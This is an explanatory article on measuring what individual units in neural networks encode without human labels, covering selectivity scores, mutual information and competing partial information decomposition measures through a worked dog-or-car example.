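# Measuring What Individual Units in a Neural Network Encode Without Human Labels

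## What a unit encodes and why measuring it usually needs labels

An artificial neural network consists of many simple components, each of which produces a number or a short list of numbers for every input. A unit is any of these components whose activity a researcher measures. It may be a neuron, an attention head (the part of a language model that moves information from one word position to another) or an expert module (one of several sub-networks in a layer, only a few of which process any given input). Brain cells and brain regions also count as units, because neuroscientists ask the same questions about them.

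To find out what a unit encodes, researchers usually run many inputs through the network, record how active the unit is on each one, and compare its activity with labels, which are categories that people have assigned to the inputs, such as "dog" or "past tense". If a unit responds strongly to pictures of dogs and hardly at all to other pictures, they treat it as a dog detector. A unit's selectivity is the degree to which it responds to one thing and not to others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that both the word and the practice come from neuroscience.

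The comparison can only be as good as the list of labels. A classifier that sorts pictures into ten kinds comes with ten labels, but a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in ordinary text, and nobody has a complete list of the properties of text that help it do this. Information theory might avoid this problem, because its quantities apply to any variables, whether or not people have names for them. Williams and Beer (2010) introduced the most detailed tool for this, partial information decomposition (PID), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. PID divides the information that several variables carry about another variable into a part that they share, parts that only one of them carries, and a part that appears only when they are considered together.

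### Features and the units that mix them

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, whether or not people have a name for it. A more precise definition is hard to give. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat", although it looks like a mixture of two. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a protein-folding model may have discovered about chemistry that chemists have not. They leaned towards the third, that a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular.

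*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise allows for reusable pieces of information that have no natural description in human language, and notes that research has mostly not studied them. So even a very long list of labels can miss what a unit responds to.

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. According to Elhage and colleagues, few neurons in large language models seem to match a single clean feature. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of *n* neurons can have at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. If each feature has its own direction and few features are present at a time, the overlap between directions causes little interference.

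The toy networks in that paper had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present in most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so some of its units must be polysemantic. But a layer can have polysemantic units without being in superposition. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that such units can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Measuring how much one unit mixes features therefore doesn't measure superposition. For that, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as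 a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

Asking what a single neuron encodes also makes sense only if the layer's individual coordinates have a special status. They do when an activation function acts on each coordinate separately, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for these coordinates. The residual stream of a language model, the running total to which every layer adds its output, has no such special coordinates. One could rotate its coordinates and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing what the model computes, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate there to mean anything.

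Neuroscientists use a related term, mixed selectivity. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues coined it for cells in the prefrontal cortex that encode a combination of internal and external variables during a complex task. The mixing is linear if the cell's response to a combination is the sum of its responses to the parts. It is nonlinear if the parts interact, as defined in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) treat mixed selectivity and polysemantic units as one topic that the two fields share. The two concepts overlap largely but not completely, because mixed selectivity usually concerns variables that an experimenter has built into a task, such as the stimulus and the rule in force, and these may be related.

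We can try out the measures on a small example. Suppose a unit has activity 1 when a picture contains a dog (feature A), a car (feature B) or both, and activity 0 otherwise. Each feature is present in half of all pictures, independently of the other. There are therefore four equally likely cases: neither, only A, only B, and both. The unit's activity in these cases is 0, 1, 1 and 1. The unit is polysemantic because it responds to two unrelated features. It also combines them nonlinearly, since adding the two separate responses would give an activity of 2 for a picture with both.

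### Two selectivity scores and the lists behind them

The best-known score is the class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience. One averages the unit's activity over all inputs of each class. If *m* is the highest of these class means and *r* is the mean activity across all the other classes, then

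selectivity index = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*).

The index is 0 when the unit is equally active for every class and 1 when it is active for one class only. For the A-or-B unit, the result depends on who wrote the labels:

| Labels on the pictures | Highest class mean | Mean of the others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither / only A / only B / both | 1 | 0.667 | 0.20 |
| A present / A absent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
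| A or B present / neither present | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The unit and the pictures are the same in every row. The unit appears perfectly selective when "dog or car" is a single label, but rather unselective when the pictures are sorted into four kinds.

The other family of scores rests on mutual information, which in turn rests on entropy. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value. Each outcome with probability *p* contributes a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, and the entropy H averages the surprise over the outcomes. The A-or-B unit, whose activity we can call Y, fires with probability 3/4 and is silent with probability 1/4, so

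H(Y) = ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 = 0.811 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once A is known. If A is present, the unit always fires, so no uncertainty remains. If A is absent, the unit fires only if B is present, so one bit of uncertainty remains. The average is 0.5 bits, so I(Y; A) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. A and B play the same role, so I(Y; B) is also 0.311 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so A carries as much information about the unit as the unit carries about A. It also doesn't depend on the form of the relationship, so a unit that falls silent for dogs carries as much information about them as a unit that fires for them.

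The class selectivity index is low for a unit that carries a little information about every class, a limitation that Morcos and colleagues acknowledge, while mutual information identifies such a unit. In the networks they trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activity during training, units had a lower selectivity index but higher mutual information with the class than in networks trained without it.

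*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) turns mutual information into a selectivity score. The method first computes a normalised mutual information, from 0 to 1, between a neuron's activity and each concept on a list. The neuron's selectivity for one concept is that concept's share of the total over the list. For the A-or-B unit, selectivity for A is 1 if the list contains only A, and 0.5 if it also contains B. Adding a third label, "A or B", lowers it to 0.22 (0.311 out of 1.434) if mutual information is measured in bits without the paper's normalisation.

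A neuron's shares over *C* concepts add up to 1, so its average selectivity is 1/*C* whatever the neuron does. Knauer and colleagues studied TabPFN, a model for tabular data, on records from a hospital emergency department. They used diagnostic codes as the concepts at three levels of detail: 354 narrow codes, 282 intermediate ones and 24 broad ones. The average share is therefore 0.003 for the narrow codes and 0.042 for the broad ones. Fewer than 1% of neurons passed their significance test, which compares the scores with those from shuffled labels. The neuron–concept pairs that passed fell into two clusters, one with low selectivity for the narrow and intermediate codes and one with high selectivity for the broad codes. The researchers attribute this gap to the normalisation.

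The same caution applies to an earlier score from *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026), which replaces mutual information with a measure of how unusual a neuron's mutual information is among all neurons. Grandmother cells are hypothetical cells that respond to only one concept. The highest selectivity Knauer and Rodner found was 0.73, and they concluded that they had not identified any such cell. This conclusion covers only the codes on their list.

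Plain mutual information, reported without the division, does not change when the list gets longer, but it still depends on labels through the choice of variable. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, give the example of a neuron recorded while an animal looks at pictures of fruit. Describing the pictures as red or green yields a different amount of information from describing them as apples or pears. Similarly, a researcher studying the A-or-B unit with a label for dogs and none for cars finds 0.311 of the unit's 0.811 bits and takes it for an unreliable dog detector. In an artificial network without random components, the unit's activity is a function of the input, so the missing 0.5 bits must come from some unlabelled property rather than noise, but mutual information does not identify that property.

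Neither kind of score was a good predictor of which units a network needs. Morcos and colleagues silenced units one at a time and measured how much the network's performance fell. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the drop in performance was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor.

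Silencing one unit can be misleading because other units may carry the same information and compensate. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore trained networks with a penalty on the selectivity index itself. On CIFAR-10, they reduced mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of roughly 2%. These experiments concern selectivity for classes, and Morcos and colleagues left open whether the result extends to features. Still, they are a good reason to distinguish what a unit encodes from how the network uses it.

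### Three equations with four unknowns

Scoring a unit against one feature at a time misses how features combine. In the A-or-B example, each feature alone carries 0.311 bits about the unit, while the two together determine it completely and so carry all 0.811 bits. The separate amounts add up to only 0.623 bits, and mutual information alone does not show where the rest comes from.

PID is meant to supply one. It calls the variable of interest the target and the variables that carry information about it the sources. For two sources it divides the information into four parts, or atoms. Redundant information is available from each source separately. Unique information is available from one source and not from the other, which makes two atoms, one per source. Synergistic information, or synergy, is available only from both sources together. With the unit Y as target and A and B as sources, the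 atoms have to satisfy three equations:

I(Y; A) = redundant + unique to A = 0.311

I(Y; B) = redundant + unique to B = 0.311

I(Y; A, B) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic = 0.811

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual information, which one can calculate. The right-hand sides contain four unknowns. Subtracting the first two equations from the third removes the unique atoms and leaves

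synergistic − redundant = 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits,

and that is as far as the equations go. If no atom may be negative, redundancy can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.311 bits. Three of the possible solutions are:

| Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.339 |
| 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Intuition does not settle the matter either. Dogs and cars occur independently of each other, which suggests that they share no information and redundancy is zero. But when a picture contains both, either one is enough to establish that the unit fires, which suggests that both provide the same information. Choosing a row requires a redundancy measure, a formula that fixes the amount of redundant information. Wibral and colleagues explain that fixing any one atom is enough, since the equations then determine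 the other three.

Some cases need no such formula. If the unit fired when *exactly* one of A and B was present, neither feature alone would carry any information about it, but the two together would carry one bit, so the whole bit would have to be synergy. If A and B were copies of the same variable and the unit repeated it, the whole bit would have to be redundant. The A-or-B unit lies between these extremes, as most real units presumably do. Even for that unit, the equations imply that synergy is at least 0.189 bits under any redundancy measure that gives no negative atoms.

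The difference between synergy and redundancy is called interaction information, a measure much older than PID. It can be negative, which puzzled its users because negative information is hard to interpret. Williams and Beer showed that the measure combines two separate quantities and is negative when redundancy exceeds synergy. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) stresses that both can be present at once. A value near zero may therefore mean that there is little of either or a great deal of both. Measuring how strongly a unit mixes its features requires the separate amounts, but these quickly become harder to compute, as the number of atoms rises from 4 with two sources to 18 with three.

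### The unit as source and the unit as target

So far the unit has been the target, and we have described feature mixing by asking how features, or inputs more generally, combine to drive it. Selectivity instead concerns what the unit's activity reveals about a class, stimulus or feature, so the unit is now a source and that other variable is the target.

Mutual information is symmetric, so for a single pair of variables it doesn't matter which one is the target. It does matter for PID, as Williams and Beer noted from the start. In the same example, let feature A (dog) be the target, and let the unit Y and feature B (car) be the sources. The unit carries 0.311 bits about A. B is independent of A, so it carries no information about A, and redundancy must be zero. Together the unit and B carry 0.5 bits about A. When there is no car in the picture, the unit fires exactly when there is a dog.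 When there is a car, the unit always fires, so its firing gives no information about the dog. This leaves 0.311 bits unique to the unit and 0.189 bits of synergy. The equations therefore determine every atom when A is the target, but not when the unit is, even though the probabilities are the same in both cases.

Wibral and colleagues describe a similar reversal with two cells in the visual system that respond to neighbouring spots. Four stimuli are equally likely: no bar, a short bar on the first spot, a short bar on the second, or a long bar across both. Each cell carries 1 bit about the stimulus, and the pair carries 2. A downstream neuron fires only when exactly one of the two cells is active. Each cell alone carries no information about that neuron, but the pair carries 1 bit, all of it synergy. The activity of the two cells is identical in both calculations, so calling two units "synergistic"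 is incomplete without specifying the target.

### What can take the place of a label

The three equations contain only probabilities, so PID does not need human labels. It does need a target, but this can be any variable that a researcher can record alongside the sources.

Using the whole input as the target does not reveal what a unit responds to. If the unit's activity is a function of the input, knowing the input removes all uncertainty about the unit, and the mutual information between them equals the unit's entropy. The A-or-B unit carries 0.811 bits about the whole input, and so does any other unit that fires three quarters of the time, whatever it responds to. A useful target has to be coarser than the input, and someone has to decide which differences between inputs it keeps. Knauer and colleagues propose PID as an extension of their tool. With diagnostic codes as the target, PID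 would show which neurons share information about a code and which contribute only in combination, but it would still depend on the list of codes.

Researchers have tried several other choices. Class labels remain the baseline for judging them.

| What stands in for the label | What researchers measure with it |
|---|---|
| Class labels (the baseline) | The information that neurons in a small classifier carry about the class |
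| Stimuli | The information that biological neurons carry about what an experimenter presented |
| Tokens and positions | The information that neurons in a language model carry about a token or its place in the text |
| The unit's own inputs | How the inputs combine to determine the unit's output |
| Nothing at all | Whether redundancy or synergy dominates a group of units, by means of the O-information, a single number that needs no target |
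| The units' own future | The information that brain regions or attention heads carry about their own later activity |
| Features found by a sparse autoencoder | How many features a layer represents, with learned features in place of a list that people wrote |

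## Competing definitions of redundant information

The three PID equations do not determine the amount of redundant information, so it has to be defined by a separate redundancy measure. Williams and Beer proposed one with the framework, but critics soon found that it behaved oddly, and researchers have been proposing replacements ever since. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best one. The measures give different answers even when every probability is known exactly.

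### Five measures applied to the A-or-B unit

In the formulas below, S₁ and S₂ are the sources, T is the target, and lowercase letters stand for particular values. For the A-or-B unit, the sources are the features A (dog) and B (car), and the target is the unit's activity.

Williams and Beer's measure, I_min, rests on the idea that two sources share as much as the less informative of them provides. It makes this comparison separately for each value of the target. The specific information that a source S provides about the value t is

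I(S; t) = Σₛ p(s|t) log₂ [p(t|s) / p(t)],

and the redundancy is the smaller of the two amounts, averaged over the values of the target:

I_min = Σₜ p(t) · min[I(S₁; t), I(S₂; t)].

Features A and B each provide 1 bit about the unit's silence and 0.082 bits about its firing, so the redundancy is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.082 = 0.311 bits, which is all the information either feature provides alone. I_min works for any number of sources and never produces a negative atom, but it compares amounts of information without checking whether the sources provide the *same* information. Bertschinger and colleagues also noticed that describing the target in more detail can lower the redundancy, even though there is then more to know.

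Barrett's minimum mutual information (MMI) makes the comparison only once, over the whole target:

MMI = min[I(S₁; T), I(S₂; T)].

Barrett designed it for variables with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It is easy to compute, which helps explain its popularity. It has the same weakness as I_min, and also always leaves at least one of two sources with no unique information.

Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) started from unique information instead. Imagine someone who has to choose an action whose payoff depends on the target, and who may consult only one source. S₁ has unique information if it allows a better payoff than S₂ in at least one such problem. The payoff depends on how each source relates to the target, but not on how the sources relate to each other. They therefore considered every joint distribution Q that keeps the two source–target pairs as they are, and chose the one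 in which S₁ adds least to S₂:

unique to S₁ = min over Q of I_Q(S₁; T | S₂).

The expression on the right is conditional mutual information, the information that S₁ provides about T once S₂ is known. In the A-or-B example, one can choose a Q in which dogs and cars always appear together. Half of the pictures contain both, and the unit fires for all of them. The other half contain neither, and the unit fires for half of them. Each feature has the same relationship to the unit as before, but neither adds information about the unit once the other is known. The unique information is therefore zero, and the redundancy is again 0.311 bits. Critics dislike that this redundancy comes from an imagined set of pictures in which dogs and cars never occur apart, when they occur independently in the real pictures. The measure also works only for two sources.

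Ince's common change in surprisal (2017) looks at individual cases before averaging. The pointwise information i(s; t) = log₂ [p(t|s) / p(t)] is positive if observing s makes the actual target value more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. In each case, the overlap between the sources is

c = i(s₁; t) + i(s₂; t) − i(s₁, s₂; t).

Ince counts c as redundancy only if it has the same sign as all three terms, and otherwise counts the case as zero. Ince then averages over the cases, using the highest-entropy distribution that preserves the joint distribution of every pair of variables. For the A-or-B unit, this is the actual distribution.

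Only pictures with both a dog and a car contribute to the redundancy. The dog raises the probability of firing from 3/4 to 1, a gain of 0.415 bits. The car does the same, as do the two together, so the overlap is 0.415 bits. In a picture with only a dog, the dog makes firing more probable and the absence of a car makes it less probable, so the two changes have opposite signs. In a picture with neither, each absence provides 1 bit and the two together provide 2, so there is no overlap. The redundancy is ¼ × 0.415 = 0.104 bits. The drawbacks are that atoms can be negative, that adding a source can increase redundancy, and that a tiny change in the probabilities can make the result jump, which is a problem for anyone who estimates probabilities from a sample.

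Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2021) based their measure, shared exclusions or I_sx, on what two observers both know. One observer sees that S₁ = s₁ and the other sees that S₂ = s₂. Both can be sure of the weaker statement "S₁ = s₁ or S₂ = s₂", and the redundancy is the information in that statement:

I_sx = Σ p(s₁, s₂, t) log₂ [p(t | S₁ = s₁ or S₂ = s₂) / p(t)].

| Picture | What both observers know | Probability of the unit's actual response | Bits |
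|---|---|---|---|
| Both | a dog or a car is present | rises from 3/4 to 1 | +0.415 |
| Neither | a dog or a car is missing | rises from 1/4 to 1/3 | +0.415 |
| Only a dog | a dog is present or a car is missing | falls from 3/4 to 2/3 | −0.170 |
| Only a car | a car is present or a dog is missing | falls from 3/4 to 2/3 | −0.170 |

The average is 0.123 bits. I_sx handles any number of sources and extends to continuous variables, but it allows negative atoms.

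The five measures divide the unit's 0.811 bits as follows:

| Measure | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Common change in surprisal | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| Shared exclusions (I_sx) | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.311 |

I_min, MMI and Bertschinger's measure agree here because A and B are related to the unit in the same way. A researcher who uses synergy to measure feature mixing would attribute 62% of the unit's information to mixing under these three measures, 38% under I_sx and 36% under Ince's measure. Griffith and colleagues count information as redundant only if it can be worked out with certainty from either source alone. Independent features share no such information, so the redundancy is zero and the share of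 synergy falls to 23%.

### The two-bit copy

The most discussed example in this literature is even simpler. The sources are still the two independent features, but the target is the pair itself, which has four possible values: neither, only A, only B and both. Each source provides 1 bit about the target, and together they provide 2. The equations then imply that synergy and redundancy are equal, but if no atom is negative, their shared value can be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit.

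| Measure | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min and MMI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues; common change in surprisal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions (I_sx) | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

I_min and MMI give 1 bit of redundancy because each source provides 1 bit. Bertschinger's measure gives zero redundancy. The target already determines both features, so the measure allows no alternative set of pictures and counts each feature's bit as unique. Under I_sx, the information both observers share rules out one of the four cases. This raises the probability of the actual case from 1/4 to 1/3, which gives 0.415 bits of redundancy.

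Harder and colleagues (2013) considered I_min's result plainly wrong. They argued that the two sources have nothing in common, since one indicates whether there is a dog and the other whether there is a car. They proposed the identity property, which requires the redundancy to equal the mutual information I(S₁; S₂) when the target is the pair (S₁, S₂). Ince later proposed a weaker version, independent identity, which requires only that the redundancy about the pair be zero when the sources are independent.

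The opposing argument begins by renaming the target's values 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of "neither", "only A" and so on. The probabilities stay the same, but nothing marks the target as a pair any more, so the phrase "its own part", used for what each source reveals of the target, no longer refers to anything. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, add that a measure can violate the identity property without confusing amount with content. I_sx does so, and its redundancy has a definite meaning, which is what the observers' shared knowledge reveals.

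*A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy* (Kolchinsky, 2019) describes two kinds of redundancy: source redundancy, which comes from correlations between the sources, and mechanistic redundancy, which can arise between independent sources because both are related to the target in a similar way. All the redundancy in the A-or-B unit is mechanistic. Anyone who says that independent sources can never share information has to reject this redundancy, along with all five results in the first comparison.

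Accepting redundancy in the A-or-B unit while keeping independent identity also creates a problem. Under Bertschinger's measure, the two features share 0.311 bits about the unit's activity but nothing about the pair of features, even though the pair determines the activity. Liardi and colleagues list this conflict as a theorem. If a measure never gives negative redundancy, satisfies independent identity, and never loses redundancy when the target becomes more detailed, it must assign zero redundancy to the A-or-B unit and to every other function of two independent sources.

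This disagreement matters a great deal for research without labels, which has no class label to serve as an agreed target. The natural target is then often a joint state of the system, such as several properties of the input at once, the activity of a whole layer, or, in time-delayed decompositions, the later state of the same units. Suppose that two units each hold one bit, keep it from one moment to the next and never interact. With their present states as sources and their joint future state as target, this is the two-bit copy. I_min and MMI, which is among the most widely used definitions, give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, whereas Bertschinger's measure assigns 1 bit of unique information to each unit. These answers lie at opposite ends of the permitted range. Researchers who work without human labels are therefore more likely to use the targets on which the definitions disagree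 most.

### Why no measure can satisfy everyone

Many measures of redundant information exist, and several theorems show that no formula can settle the choice among them, because properties that seem reasonable individually contradict each other.

Rauh and colleagues (2014) proved the best-known of these results, which concerns the identity property. Suppose the sources are dog (A), car (B), and a third feature X that is present when exactly one of A and B is. The target is all three together. Any two of the features determine the third, so the target contains only 2 bits, but each feature alone provides 1 bit. These contributions add up to 3 bits, so if no atom is negative, at least two of the features must share information about the target.

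Any two of them, say A and X, are independent, and together they determine the third, B. The target is therefore equivalent to the pair (A, X), so the identity property gives A and X zero redundancy. The same holds for the other two pairs, which contradicts the overlap.

Matthias and colleagues showed that the proof needs only independent identity, a weaker assumption than the one Rauh and colleagues had used, and that the contradiction appears whenever there are three or more sources. They also stated an assumption that the original proof had left implicit, re-encoding invariance, which means that renaming the values of a variable leaves the atoms unchanged. With two sources there is no contradiction, since Bertschinger's measure satisfies all three properties.

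Their own main theorem applies to two sources as well, and it does not involve the identity property at all. It concerns the target chain rule. Ordinary mutual information lets us learn about a target in two parts T₁ and T₂ one after the other, and the amounts add up. The target chain rule asks the same of redundancy:

redundancy about (T₁, T₂) = redundancy about T₁ + redundancy about T₂ once T₁ is known.

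Let the sources be A and B, and let the target be A together with X, the feature that marks exactly one of the two. We can add up the redundancy in either order:

- **A first.** B provides no information about A, so they share none. Once A is known, source A has nothing further to add about X, so again they share nothing. The total is 0.
- **X first.** Neither A nor B alone provides any information about X, so they share none. Once X is known, however, A and B determine each other, and each of them determines A completely. They share 1 bit, and the total is 1.

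Both calculations use the same target with its parts in a different order, so non-negative atoms, the target chain rule and re-encoding invariance cannot all hold. The target (A, X) is also a re-encoding of the two-bit copy, and the two totals, 0 and 1, are the same values that Bertschinger's measure and I_min give for that copy.

Liardi and colleagues independently reached a closely related result, that no measure satisfying Williams and Beer's original axioms can obey the target chain rule. The axioms require that the order of the sources does not matter, that a single source's redundancy equals its mutual information, and that adding a source never increases redundancy and leaves it unchanged if the added source already determines another one. A researcher who decomposes the information about one property of a stimulus and then about another will therefore get results that depend on the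 order, and cannot add them up to a result for the whole stimulus.

In *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, Gutknecht (2026) compared two ways to decompose the information that other sources add when one source is already known. The first takes the full decomposition, discards the atoms that the known source provides, and regroups the rest. The second fixes the known source at each of its values, computes a new decomposition for each, and averages the results. The two procedures are guaranteed to agree only if redundancy obeys a source chain rule. Gutknecht proved that with three or more sources, no PID with non-negative atoms obeys this rule.

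His counterexample can be restated with dogs and cars. The target is whether there is a dog. The sources are the A-or-B unit, an A-and-B unit that fires only when both a dog and a car are present, and the car itself. The A-or-B unit shows whether there is a dog only in pictures without a car, and the A-and-B unit does so only in pictures with one. Once we know whether there is a car, only one of the two units carries information about the dog, so they share none. The car alone also carries no information about the dog. By the source chain rule, the redundancy between "A-or-B unit plus car" and "A-and-B unit plus car" must be zero.

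But if we ignore the car, each unit provides 0.311 bits about the dog and the two together provide only 0.5 bits. If no atom is negative, the units must share at least 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.5 = 0.122 bits, and adding the car cannot reduce what they share. The redundancy would therefore have to be both zero and at least 0.122 bits. I_min keeps its atoms non-negative but gives 0.5 bits where the rule requires zero. I_sx satisfies the rule, but its redundancy falls from 0.21 bits to zero when the car is added.

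This problem arises whenever researchers hold one feature constant and ask how two units share information about another. With a non-negative measure, "what these units share, given the car" can have two different answers, so researchers have to say which one they mean.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) argue in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* that the problem lies in how PID identifies atoms, which is by the groups of sources that give access to each one. In Rauh's example, the axioms together with independent identity produce three atoms of 1 bit each, although the total is only 2 bits. Lyu and colleagues regard the three atoms as the same contribution seen from three sides, a connection that PID's way of identifying atoms cannot express. They also show that for three or more sources, two systems can have identical atoms but different total information.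 If they are right, changing the axioms will not help in general.

When the target consists of the three sources themselves, they fix this by leaving one of the three linked atoms out of the sum, which brings the total in Rauh's example back to 2 bits. Kolchinsky also changes the usual accounting by defining redundancy separately from union information, the information available from at least one source, and dropping the set-theory rule that relates the two. Matthias and colleagues object that the results no longer decompose mutual information. They argue that what a source provides is either also available from the other source or not, so the redundant and unique parts must add up to the whole to deserve their names. This objection is persuasive if the goal is to say what share of a unit's information is redundant, but less so if the goal is only a good measure of redundancy.

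### What a negative atom means

Allowing negative atoms avoids the two contradictions that involve the identity property and the source chain rule, but it is then difficult to explain how an amount of information can be less than zero.

I_sx can be negative because the information that observers share can be misleading, which is called misinformation. Suppose a unit fires when exactly one of A (a dog) and B (a car) is present, and the picture contains neither, so the unit is silent. One observer sees that there is no dog, and the other sees that there is no car. Both therefore know that at least one of the two is missing, which leaves three equally likely cases: neither, only a dog, and only a car. The unit is silent only in the first, so the shared knowledge misleadingly lowers the probability of its actual response from 1/2 to 1/3. The other three possible pictures give the same result,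 so the redundancy is log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits.

Under any measure without negative atoms, this unit's single bit is all synergy. Under I_sx, each feature has 0.585 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.415 bits. Neither feature alone provides any information about the unit, so the positive unique information only cancels the negative, misleading shared part. The 0.585 bits are therefore not evidence that the unit responds to dogs specifically. Atoms of mixed sign can be useful, but they can't be read as shares of the total information.

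I_sx also splits into an informative and a misinformative part, neither of which has negative atoms, so the origin of each negative value is clear. Griffith's common-information measure, by contrast, has negative synergy in Gutknecht's example, and Gutknecht knows of no interpretation for it. Matthias and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a measure with negative atoms, which seems right.

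However, allowing negative atoms is not enough to preserve the target chain rule. The contradiction returns if we also require that a source with no information about the target shares none, and that sources that each determine the target share all the information about it. I_sx does not meet the first requirement. In the example above, neither feature alone is informative about the unit, yet their redundancy is not zero.

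### Does the choice matter in practice?

One reply is that the measures usually agree on real data. The best support for this is Barrett's result that I_min, Harder's measure and Bertschinger's measure all equal MMI when two sources and a one-dimensional target are jointly Gaussian. The A-or-B unit shows similar agreement, although it is not Gaussian.

This support does not cover Ince's measure or I_sx, which differed from the others even on the A-or-B unit. It also does not extend to joint targets, because Venkatesh and Schamberg's generalisation of MMI to such targets satisfies the identity property and MMI does not. A unit whose activation function replaces negative values with zero isn't Gaussian in any case. Liardi and colleagues compared the measures' formal properties in more detail than anyone else, but did not test them on empirical data.

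Measures can agree without giving a sensible answer. Consider a unit that adds two independent Gaussian inputs and some Gaussian noise, all with the same variance. Each input alone provides ½ log₂(3/2) = 0.292 bits about the unit's activity, and together they provide ½ log₂ 3 = 0.792 bits. The measures in Barrett's result all give 0.292 bits of redundancy, no unique information for either input, and 0.5 bits of synergy, even though the inputs are independent and the unit only adds them. High synergy under these measures therefore does not prove that a unit combines its inputs nonlinearly.

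The other reply is that no single measure is correct and that the choice should depend on the question. Liardi and colleagues offer criteria for choosing. For units that evolve over time, a researcher may expect independent units to have only unique information about their joint future, which rules out I_min, MMI and I_sx. If the atoms are to be amounts of information that someone could transmit or use, they must not be negative. If the data are noisy, small errors in the probabilities should cause only small changes in the atoms, which counts against Ince's measure. It also matters whether the sources jointly *produce* the target, as features that drive a unit do, or are partial *observations* of it, as units that carry information about a stimulus are.

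This is the better reply, but sometimes no measure is suitable. In Liardi and colleagues' comparison, only three measures keep all atoms non-negative with three or more sources: I_min, MMI and a more recent one by Mages and colleagues. All three violate independent identity, as Rauh's theorem implies they must. Anyone who studies three units, wants non-negative atoms and expects independent units to share no information about their joint state will therefore not find a suitable measure, even if their question is clear.

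Ordinary mutual information is still enough to determine how much a particular result depends on the choice of measure. If no atom is negative, the redundancy between two sources is at most the smaller of I(S₁; T) and I(S₂; T), and at least the larger of zero and I(S₁; T) + I(S₂; T) − I(S₁, S₂; T). For two units that are exact copies of each other, these limits are equal, so every non-negative measure gives the same answer. For the A-or-B unit and the two-bit copy, the limits allow anything from no redundancy to as much as each source provides on its own, so the reported amount depends entirely on the measure.

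## Estimating information from unit activations

The A-or-B unit had only two possible activities, and we knew the probability of each. Real units usually produce decimal numbers, and researchers observe them on a limited sample of inputs. Either of these can make a unit seem to carry information that it doesn't, under any redundancy measure.

### Infinite and constant information

Suppose a unit's activity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the input determines it completely. If we sort the activity into ten bins of equal width, its entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. With a hundred bins it is 6.64 bits, and with a thousand it is 9.97 bits. Because the input determines the activity, this entropy equals the mutual information between the input and the binned activity. Each tenfold increase in the number of bins adds another 3.32 bits, and without binning the mutual information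 is infinite.

With a finite dataset, the estimate is finite but not useful. If the dataset contains 50,000 different, equally likely pictures, the uncertainty about which one the network is processing is log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits. If no two pictures produce exactly the same activations in a layer, the layer's activity identifies the picture, so every such layer carries all 15.6 bits, both before and after training. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* that the mapping from inputs to activations is almost always one-to-one. The information is therefore either infinite or equal to the entropy of the dataset's inputs or labels.

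PID has the same problem. If the pictures belong to ten equally common classes and each picture gives a unit a slightly different activity, that activity identifies the picture and therefore its class. Each unit then carries all 3.32 bits about the class, and so does each pair of units. The upper and lower limits on redundancy are therefore both 3.32 bits. Under every non-negative measure, any two such units would be completely redundant, even in a network with random weights.

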